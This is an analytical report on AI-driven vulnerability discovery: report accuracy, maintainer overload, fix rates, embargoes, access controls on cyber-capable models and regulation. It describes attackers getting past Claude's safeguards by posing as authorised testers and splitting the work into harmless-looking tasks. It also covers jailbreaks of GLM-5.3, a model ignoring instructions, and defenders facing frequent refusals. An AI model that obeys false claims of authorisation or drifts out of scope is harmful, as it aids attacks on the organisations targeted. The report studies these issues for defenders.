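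Some evidence suggests that these reviewers think for themselves. They confirmed nine in ten of the severe findings in May but lowered the rating of almost a third of the ones they confirmed. Someone merely agreeing with the model would have left the ratings unchanged. Reproducing a flaw also takes more engagement than approving a command. Still, neither Anthropic's account nor Doyensec's includes a test of the reviewers.

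### Rules that demand proof

A programme can also make the sender do more of the checking. In 2026, Google's open-source software programme and GitHub's bounty programme both adopted rules requiring proof with a report. Neither company has published figures on how many false reports the rules have stopped or how many real ones they have discouraged.

Some people who receive reports favour the idea. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another encryption library, told Anthropic that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it right away. A proof rule also adds little work for an honest agent, because it should have run the attack anyway.

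Even a reproducible report can be rejected, because the owner may agree that the program behaves as demonstrated but not that the behaviour is a security problem. OSS Scanner's reports include a way to reproduce the behaviour, yet curl rejected more than half of those VulnCheck counted.

A programme that refused every report without a working proof would also turn away some real flaws. Among the 80 real findings in Doyensec's study, at least seven came with steps that were incomplete, broken or unconvincing. One payload had run off the edge of a PDF page. Sending these reports back is reasonable if an agent can repair them in minutes, but the findings could be lost if the agent's operator has already moved to other work.

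### A sample from the unreviewed pile

Anthropic could measure the quality of its unreviewed candidates with fairly little work by checking a random sample of about 550, drawn from every severity level. If precision is near 94%, a sample that size would estimate it to within two percentage points. The checking would take around 165 hours at Doyensec's pace. Maintainers should give the verdicts where possible, and new flaws, duplicates, ordinary bugs, flaws outside the threat model and false reports should be counted separately, because a single "confirmed" figure doesn't show the differences that matter most to maintainers.

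Someone could test the reviewers by secretly adding reports known to be false to their queue and counting how many they approve. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags. Google and GitHub could publish the number of valid and invalid reports from before and after they changed their rules, though improvements in models over the same period would make it harder to isolate the effect of the rules.

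OSS Scanner is the best place to measure how much human review helps, because its projects have agreed to receive unreviewed reports. Anthropic could send a random half of the reports through review first and ask maintainers to record their time. It could then compare the minutes maintainers spend for each flaw they decide to fix, with and without review, and weigh any savings against the days that review added. If review saved a project two minutes per flaw but delayed reports by six weeks, the project would probably choose to go without it.

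## Whether owners can fix what agents report

A correctly reported flaw stays open until somebody fixes it. On 5 November 2026 the maintainers of curl received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner in a single email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of them described a real problem, but the team counted only five as vulnerabilities and the other 36 as ordinary bugs. That share of vulnerabilities is well below the 44% in VulnCheck's count, and Stenberg notes that the team now has a stricter threshold for calling a flaw a low-severity vulnerability. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

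curl copes better than most projects would, because Stenberg works on it full-time and several long-standing maintainers share the security work. It has still changed how it takes reports several times in 2026.

### From false reports to too many real ones

curl began paying bounties in April 2019. Over the life of the programme, about $100,000 in rewards brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and for years more than 15% of submissions were real. By July 2025 only about 5% of that year's were, according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. About two reports arrived each week. Each one occupied three or four people, usually for half an hour but sometimes for as long as three hours apiece. Even at the quick end, the team was spending about 30 hours on reports for every real flaw. Most of its members were volunteers who might have three hours a week for curl.

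curl's bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg suspected that the money was attracting people who sent in whatever an AI had told them. HackerOne's figures showed that curl was unusual, since the number of reports to comparable programmes such as Ruby and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

Many more good reports followed. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that 15 to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Many of the rest described real bugs that weren't security problems. Ending the bounty may have improved the reports, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same change, so better models probably contributed more.

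When the number of reports doubles and the share that are real triples, maintainers have six times as many flaws to repair. Each real flaw needs a fix, a search for similar mistakes, a security advisory, a CVE record and a release, whereas a maintainer can simply close a false report. By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as its bounty programme had produced in almost seven years. Smaller projects have seen steeper rises. In a comment quoted by Willison, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, wrote that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the month before his comment.

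In October, Stenberg described curl's main maintainers as overloaded and "brought to the brink". Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and only more serious ones privately. He hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. He accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit flaws, and limits it to those that would do modest harm. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell into that group.

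Some of curl's users have told its maintainer to ignore reports written with AI. He answered in a post called *"ignore the slop"* that the reports are now mostly accurate, and that a flaw is just as dangerous to users no matter who or what found it.

### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath and colleagues compared how often reports from different programmes lead to a fix, and grouped the programmes by how their reports reach the owner. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, continuously fuzzes open-source projects that have integrated it. Project Zero, Big Sleep and the AI bug-hunting project FuzzingBrain send outside maintainers a few carefully chosen reports. Others send reports in bulk. They include syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports crashes automatically, and Patch the Planet, run by the security company Trail of Bits.

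| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the owner's work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
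| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Owners fixed 58 to 94% of the curated reports and 5 to 26% of the bulk ones. The gap predates AI agents, since the syzbot figures cover 2019 to 2023.

The senders' fix rates differ for reasons besides the number of reports, so sending fewer would not necessarily get 90% of them fixed. Project Zero reported largely to big companies that pay people to fix flaws, while Anthropic's reports went to open-source projects that often depend on volunteers. The flaws also differed in severity, and owners fix a flaw that lets strangers take over a machine before one that causes a rare crash. The reports that Anthropic sent directly had no outside review, so more of them may be false. XBOW's total includes duplicates and rejected reports,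 which nobody was going to fix.

The programmes also had different amounts of time to fix the reported bugs. Only the OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures are based on the same 90-day period for every report. The others are running totals, in which a report sent yesterday counts as unfixed.

By its own count, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May 2026 and knew of 97 patches (6%). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (12%). But the number of reports without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers were patching roughly 100 a month, so the rest would take them nearly four years at that pace. Some of the rest are false or not worth fixing, so the real backlog is smaller. The reports do seem to be reaching maintainers, who had responded to 3,635 of them (71%), according to Anthropic.

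A low share can also come from volume alone. If a project can repair ten flaws a month, a finder who sends it ten a month will see nearly all of them fixed, and one who sends forty will see a quarter fixed, although the maintainers do the same work. Bulk senders can therefore reply that they get more flaws fixed in total. Maintainers have repaired 629 of Anthropic's findings, compared with 82 of Big Sleep's. But every extra report takes time to read, and once a project is at its limit, that time is taken from repairs. The order of repair also starts to matter a great deal, and a maintainer with forty reports and inflated severity ratings may easily fix less serious flaws first.

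### Twice the flaws at the same speed

If owners everywhere were falling behind, public records would probably show it. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly figure almost quadrupled during 2026, reaching 16,949 in October. Severe flaws also made up more of the total. In 2025, 46% of records had a rating of high or critical, compared with 56% in the four months to October 2026, and the share still rose when the comparison was limited to the same issuers and the same types of flaw. In software whose age can be determined, severe flaws at least ten years old came to light 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

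AI systems may explain the increase in records, though only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 records name one as the finder. Most records name no tool, so the true share must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Six of the organisations that issue records account for two-thirds of the increase. A change in how they issue records could have inflated the total, though about two-thirds of the largest issuers published more.

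The time taken to fix flaws has hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix them. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to release a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The latest quarter has the highest median on record, 148 days, but this is based on only 28 cases. Google's Chrome team has become somewhat faster, with its median for flaws reported by outsiders falling from 50 days in 2020 to 2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026.

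Attacks have not clearly sped up either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have used. For flaws that it listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code appeared a little later in 2026, at a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Attackers had already become much faster before AI agents could find flaws in real software. The security firm Mandiant found that the average time from patch to first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023.

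Lbath and colleagues offer two interpretations. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale, or may be using them in ways the catalogues don't capture. The records are not enough to tell which is right.

The first reading fits large vendors better than it fits volunteers. A median time to fix covers only fixed flaws. A project that fixed a quarter of its reported flaws within a month and never fixed the rest would still have a median of a month or less. The steady figures are therefore compatible with the thousands of unpatched reports to open-source projects. If the second reading is right, those reports describe a danger that attackers have not yet exploited.

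In individual cases, attacks can quickly follow a patch. In July 2026 Searchlight Cyber, a security company, used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw in WordPress that let strangers run code on a website without logging in. The search took about ten hours and cost about $25. Public exploits circulated within hours of the patch, and attacks began in less than two days. That speed is not far outside the usual range for flaws that attackers exploit, though it is alarming for anyone who runs a WordPress site.

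### Several finders with the same flaw

Coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret for a period called an embargo. At the old rediscovery estimate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. If agents made rediscovery twenty times as frequent (an invented figure), the chance would be about 25% over 90 days and 9% over 30 days.

No one has published the current rate at which different people find the same flaw, but Galea Curmi and Wilde's repeated runs suggest it could be high when they use the same agent on the same code. When a model's two runs found similar numbers of flaws, the second typically repeated between about half and nine-tenths of the first one's findings. Two people working independently with the same agent and code should therefore expect a large overlap. The chance that they pick the same code is harder to estimate, though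 it must be high for famous programs. More people are also looking for flaws. CVE records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier.

PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other websites, had such a collision in the autumn. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI all found and reported the pair of severe flaws now known as PHP2Shell. The Wiz team used AI models to find the first flaw on 19 August. Its timeline, which Willison reproduces, shows that it reported the flaws on 24 August, PHP's security team acknowledged them on 21 September, and fixes came out on 21 October, the day after details leaked.

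Lbath and colleagues add that attempts to exploit the flaw began before the embargo ended. The attackers may have used the leak, so these attempts don't prove that they found the flaw independently. The whole process took 58 days, which is quick by the Zero Day Initiative's figures, but 28 of those days passed before PHP began work on a coordinated fix.

Shorter deadlines reduce the chance of a collision but put pressure on owners who are already slow. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply to severe flaws from January 2027, the PHP deadline would have expired two days after the acknowledgement. Even curl would have had only one day to spare. OSS Scanner reported a high-severity flaw to curl on 15 September 2026. The team confirmed it within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. That release also fixed 21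 less severe vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

The Linux kernel's maintainers have gone further and now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, on the assumption that others with the same model can find it too. Stanley (2026) objected on an open-source security mailing list that public models are slow and expensive, so the argument amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. His objection was reasonable in April but weakened three months later, when a serious WordPress flaw cost $25 to find. Stanley nevertheless tells colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about drafting secret advisories or fixes with shared AI services.

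An embargo can also fail because somebody gives away a clue. Open-source projects usually fix flaws in public code before users get the fix in the next release, and developers have sometimes relied on nobody noticing what an unremarkable change was for. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, showed that his own agents could find a flaw when told only roughly what it was about. In a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he writes that he could have been exploiting it "well before the public patch was available". He concludes that even a rumour of a flaw may now be enough for an attacker.

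In the note service, a maintainer might add the missing length check under the description "tidy up message handling". A busy person might overlook that change, but an agent can read every change to the project as it appears and check whether each one fixes a vulnerability.

This is one person's demonstration, and an agent that succeeds with one hint may fail with many others. But laboratory results are consistent with it. Lbath and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write browser exploits within hours. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) treats broken embargoes as an old problem and describes how one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in another vendor's product.

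Madhavapeddy recommends faster patching and faster releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). His argument also makes curl's public handling of minor flaws look less risky, because if attackers can work out a flaw from its fix, keeping the report private protects users only until the fix appears in the public code. But a project can't release faster if its maintainers are still reading reports, and users also have to install the release. Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

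### Anthropic's ledger of hashes

If a single hint can give a flaw away, a finder needs a way to show what it has found without describing it. Anthropic does this by publishing a ledger of hashes. A hash function turns text of any length into a string of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same string. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, and nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown text from its string or to find a second text that gives the same string.

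Suppose Anthropic finds the missing length check in the note service. It writes up the details, computes their hash and puts the hash in the ledger with a date. At first, outsiders see only this entry. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the ledger also shows the discovery date and the severity ratings. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then hash the published details and check that the result matches the original entry. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays in the ledger with a mark beside it.

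The ledger makes it hard for Anthropic to alter a finding or quietly drop one that proved embarrassing. It also lets outsiders estimate roughly how many findings are waiting to be reported. On 2 November it held 7,349 entries, about 2,260 more than the number of reports sent. The findings that made up the difference were either still waiting or had been withdrawn.

The dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes them from its own records and says a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that Anthropic had a finding by a certain day, someone would need an independent copy of the ledger from that day.

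Two finders also can't tell from the ledger that they have found the same flaw, because their reports would use different words and so produce completely different hashes. Wiz, Calif and OpenAI could each have published a hash of their report on the PHP flaw without learning that the others had found it. The hashes could establish who was first, but PHP's security team would still have to read three reports.

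### Patches, limits and money

In the cases that Lbath and colleagues reviewed, maintainers accepted many of the finders' proposed fixes. They merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, and all of the patches that one agent submitted to apply existing kernel fixes to older versions of Linux. Yet owners had fixed only 24% of the flaws that Patch the Planet reported. If each patch repairs one flaw, at most about a third of those reports can have included a patch, so there is room to supply patches with more of them.

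curl's experience was more mixed. Many of the 45 reports from OSS Scanner included a patch. A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. One report was wrong in a dangerous way, because its proposed change would have introduced the very flaw it warned about. A maintainer who trusted it would have made curl less safe.

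The security company Aisle has had more success by staying involved. Its AI-assisted searches have led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, and its employees have written several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg has "nothing but positive experiences" of working with them. He seems to benefit from having a skilled person see the repair through, but that is much harder to provide for 680 projects than an automatically written patch.

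Limiting the number of reports takes fewer resources. In July 2026, curl went as far as accepting no vulnerability reports for the whole month. Stenberg writes that the maintainers recovered, returned to neglected work and received only one report, by private email, which he ignored. He knew of no resulting attack, though he said at the end of the month that it was too early to tell. The pause helped the team, but any flaw that a finder would have reported in July stayed open longer.

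A sender could instead limit how many of its reports a project has open at once. That would suit an overloaded project, provided the limit exempted flaws the sender had proved critical. Without that exemption, curl's worst flaw of the year might have waited behind a dozen trivial ones. The limit's main weakness is that it binds only the sender who adopts it. Stenberg thinks that if curl had not asked for OSS Scanner's findings, others would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. A limit set by the project, like curl's pause, applies to every honest finder, but attackers can keep searching.

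Projects can also apply stricter criteria before they treat a report as a vulnerability. curl increasingly rejects flaws that depend on combinations of options no real program would use. It can't dismiss every minor flaw, because the CVE system allows appeals, and another organisation may then issue a record whose consequences curl would still have to deal with.

Paying for review and repair addresses the shortage more directly. Under curl's old bounty arrangement, the project received 20% of each payment, so finders got four times as much as the people who had to assess and fix the flaw. That split made sense when finding flaws was the scarce skill, but much less when an agent can find a serious one for $25 and a volunteer has three hours a week to fix it.

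Users are unlikely to provide the money voluntarily. During the July pause, curl kept supporting paying customers, which gave worried companies a good reason to sign up, but none did. That leaves foundations, governments and the companies that send the reports. An AI developer that spends heavily on finding flaws in other people's code could reasonably set aside part of that budget for repairing them. Funding would take time to help, though, because a new maintainer has to learn the project before they can judge a fix.

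None of these remedies reduces the number of flaws. Lbath and colleagues find the strongest evidence for an older method, writing new code in languages that rule out common memory errors. On Android, such errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The benefit depends on the program, and by Stenberg's count, a safer language would probably have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

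### Comparisons that nobody has made yet

Fix rates would be comparable if every programme followed each month's reports for the same period, say 90 days, and published the share fixed at each severity level. Programmes should separately count false reports, duplicates and flaws that the owner decides not to fix. The median time to fix should account for reports that are still open, so that a project can't improve it by abandoning the hard ones.

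Anthropic could test the remedies in an experiment that randomly assigns projects to receive reports with or without a patch and varies how many reports arrive at a time. If a patch raised the share fixed within 90 days from 25% to 40%, about 150 reports in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. In practice, the experiment would need more, because reports to the same project share the maintainers' limited time. It should also record the hours maintainers spend, because a patch doesn't help them if checking it takes longer than writing one.

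Evidence about attacks would improve most if CVE records and incident reports named the tool involved whenever it was known. Decoy servers could add to that evidence by recording attacks that use flaws still under embargo.

The rediscovery rate is the easiest missing figure to collect. Finders could give a neutral body the file and line of each unreported flaw, and the body could publish how many flaws at least two finders had found within 30 or 90 days. Coordination centres such as CERT/CC already handle secret reports from many finders, so they could start with the reports they have.

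## Whether access controls keep the tools from attackers

Unfixed flaws would matter less if attackers couldn't run the same agents on the same code. AI developers try to stop them by restricting who can use their strongest models and for what. But an authorised test and an attack can consist of the same actions, differing only in whether the owner gave permission. The model may never have access to the policy, contract or email that grants that permission.

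OpenAI has published two responses from GPT-5.5 about an exploit for a known flaw in React, a toolkit that many websites use. An ordinary user gets a warning or a refusal, perhaps with an offer of defensive help such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. If OpenAI has verified the user, the model writes the exploit and a vulnerable demonstration program to try it on.

### What a provider can check

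Identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to show a government photo ID and sometimes to take a live selfie. Organisations give a business registration number, and testing firms that want wider access also need proof that they do this work, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in a CVE record. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, but the provider still doesn't know what the customer will attack. A thief can also take over a verified account, so Anthropic requires organisations to replace, at least every seven days, the keys that their programs use to reach the model.

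A provider could also ask for proof that the customer controls the target. The owner of the note service could publish a random string at an agreed address on the site, as companies that issue website certificates often require. A bounty hunter couldn't do this, because the site belongs to someone else. The provider would then have to read the bounty programme's rules and decide whether they cover the planned test, which is hard even for the operator.

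The provider may have no target to check when a customer is working on source code. Anyone can download an open-source program and develop an exploit on their own computer, and the same exploit may work on thousands of servers. The provider sees only the research, which looks the same whether the customer plans to report the flaw or exploit it.

Anthropic asks companies' in-house attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it largely has to take their word for it. It also generally requires members to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. An account that attacks hundreds of unrelated companies is suspicious, but a busy testing firm does the same with permission. A careful attacker can also divide the work into steps that look harmless separately, or use a different model for the last step.

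### The controls in force

Developers restrict what ordinary customers can do with a model by screening requests with separate software and training the model itself to refuse some of them. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, Anthropic unlocks blocked dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, for customers it has vetted, but never unlocks activities with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware.

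Partner-only access is stricter. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. By October, Anthropic had included its newer Mythos models in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, and individuals with a paid plan could apply.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
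|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Defence, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

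Bounty hunters who work alone can apply only for the first tier. It covers confirming a vulnerability, but Anthropic lists penetration testing under the second. A lone hunter could therefore have the owner's full permission for a test and still not get the model's help. Security firms need a separate approval before they use the programme for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

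OpenAI opened its scheme to more people from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In August, OpenAI announced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue provides a general model without the screening software, and Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to do security work and refuse fewer requests, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Individual members have had to use hardware security keys since September. OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, would get its full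 security capabilities.

AISI's simulated attacks help measure the capabilities that these controls keep from attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of them, a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations AISI was using in the spring of 2026. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. But a long attempt with the older Claude Opus 4.6 cost only about $85. Even if a stronger model cost several times as much, the price would deter few attackers who obtained it without its safeguards.

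### How far behind the open-weight models are

A provider can cut off a customer who uses a model through its service, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also undo much of the training that makes the model refuse requests. Restricting access to closed models therefore keeps their capabilities from attackers only until an open-weight model is equally capable.

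AISI measured that gap in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 had similar security skills to a closed model released four months before it. Lbath and colleagues used twelve security benchmarks to estimate a gap of about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.

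AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump in April. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared how often the two models built complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference of six exploits could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to call GLM-5.3 dangerous. But the similar results are also awkward for Anthropic, because they suggest that its restriction on Mythos Preview kept this skill scarce for only four months.

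An attack usually takes more than one exploit, and GLM-5.3 is weaker at the other steps. The security firm Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

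*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model before releasing its weights. Baptista and Chen add that the company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring don't affect someone who runs the weights on their own machine. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

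### What defenders gain from a delay

A four-month head start can help defenders. In the first month of Project Glasswing, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two releases before. If attackers had got the model on the same day as Mozilla, they could have looked for the same flaws before Mozilla had fixed them.

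Few owners are as well placed to fix flaws as Mozilla, which has its own security staff and releases its own fixes. Open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported by November, well after GLM-5.3 came out. Users also have to install each fix. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of large organisations in which a patch for programs on employees' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Until a machine is patched, the published fix can help an attacker. In one test, GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using information that was public when each came out.

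Some equipment rarely gets patched. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight models to do the most harm to industrial equipment and to devices such as old security cameras and building controls. When a camera's owner has forgotten that it runs software, delaying attackers by four months would help only if someone used the time to replace the camera or take it off the internet.

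### Attackers who posed as testers

The best-known case of misuse began with a false claim of authorisation. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was carrying out defensive tests. They also broke the attack into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions.

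An identity check would have made this harder, since the operators would have needed a convincing firm as cover. But a state can set up such a firm, with a registration number and real employees. Monitoring worked better in this case, because Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, though only after some of the attacks had succeeded.

Later cases relied less on people. Happe and colleagues report that JadePuffer, in July 2026, was the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. Someone else used an open-source harness that broke into Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. A model's provider may be able to ban the people responsible, but those people can connect the same harness to another model.

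There is little public evidence so far of harm from GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and such attacks would be hard to attribute because no provider has a record of what attackers ask a model to do when they run it on their own hardware. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service.

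Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for access controls as weak. Providers have introduced identity checks, but nobody has measured their effect on misuse. The time from disclosure to attack has hardly changed, and no source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to agents, but working controls are only one possible explanation.

### What the controls cost defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that all the leading models have frequently refused requests from many defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its screening can block legitimate defensive work. In its tests of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the screening made almost no difference because the model's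 training still led it to refuse. These requests are among the riskiest a defender could make, so the figures don't measure how often a model refuses everyday work such as reading logs.

How quickly a blocked researcher gets approved can matter more than the block itself. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved within three hours. Early approvals seemed to favour people with public work, such as published research or named CVE records. That puts a competent administrator who has never published anything at a disadvantage.

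When its usual commercial model refused to help with the July break-in, Hugging Face had to turn to an open-weight one with no time to plan. A defender gains a lot from a model that no provider can switch off. Z.ai similarly defends its releases by saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. But switching models can bring a new risk. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests. An operator who chooses it to avoid refusals would need an even stricter gateway to keep it in scope.

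Anthropic has also tried to widen defenders' access. In August 2026 it made Mythos 5's security capabilities available through partner companies' products and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits should make searching for flaws cheaper, though volunteers also need time to read the results.

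People with no training can find real flaws using unrestricted models. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, did this. He asked a free model what kind of software to examine, and it suggested WordPress plugins that manage files. He chose WPIDE, which has more than 40,000 active installations, put a copy on his laptop and followed directions from two free models, at first without understanding the terms. In six hours, he had found, tested and reported a flaw that lets an attacker trick an administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. The report passed validation within 24 hours and received a CVE record.

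Otto doubts that his bug will cause a major crisis, and one success can't show how often beginners fail. But public records suggest that many other newcomers are finding bugs too. Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of finder credits in 2026 went to people or groups who had never received one before. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Access controls on the strongest models don't prevent this kind of search. They can only affect the harder flaws and longer attacks that free models can't yet manage.

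### Export controls and the EU's AI Act

Governments have tried to control hacking tools by law before. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members extended the controls to intrusion software to restrict the sale of offensive tools abroad, but Happe and colleagues explain that the wording also hindered ordinary research. A tester could have needed an export licence to send a foreign company proof of its own vulnerability. After researchers, bounty platforms and large software vendors protested, the United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it to allow legitimate security work.

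A rule on agents would cause the same problem, because a proof of vulnerability can be a working exploit. It would also miss the models most likely to fall outside a provider's controls. China, where Z.ai is based, doesn't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar's lists also generally exempt software that is freely available to the public, which would probably cover downloadable weights. Export controls are better suited to a company that sells a finished attack product to a foreign government, because regulators can license the seller and block sales to particular buyers.

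The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates the companies that supply AI. It exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A company could therefore rely on this second exemption to test an unreleased agent on a private copy of the note service, but probably not on the live site. A university that built an agent purely for research could lose the first exemption by lending it to a hospital for routine security tests.

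These exemptions protect laboratory work without creating an obvious loophole for attackers, who would ignore the Act anyway. The Act affects access mainly indirectly, by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, which its preamble says include offensive cyber capabilities. An open licence doesn't remove that duty. But the Act doesn't specifically require developers to verify their customers, and fining a developer doesn't recover weights that people have already downloaded.

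### A test of the head start

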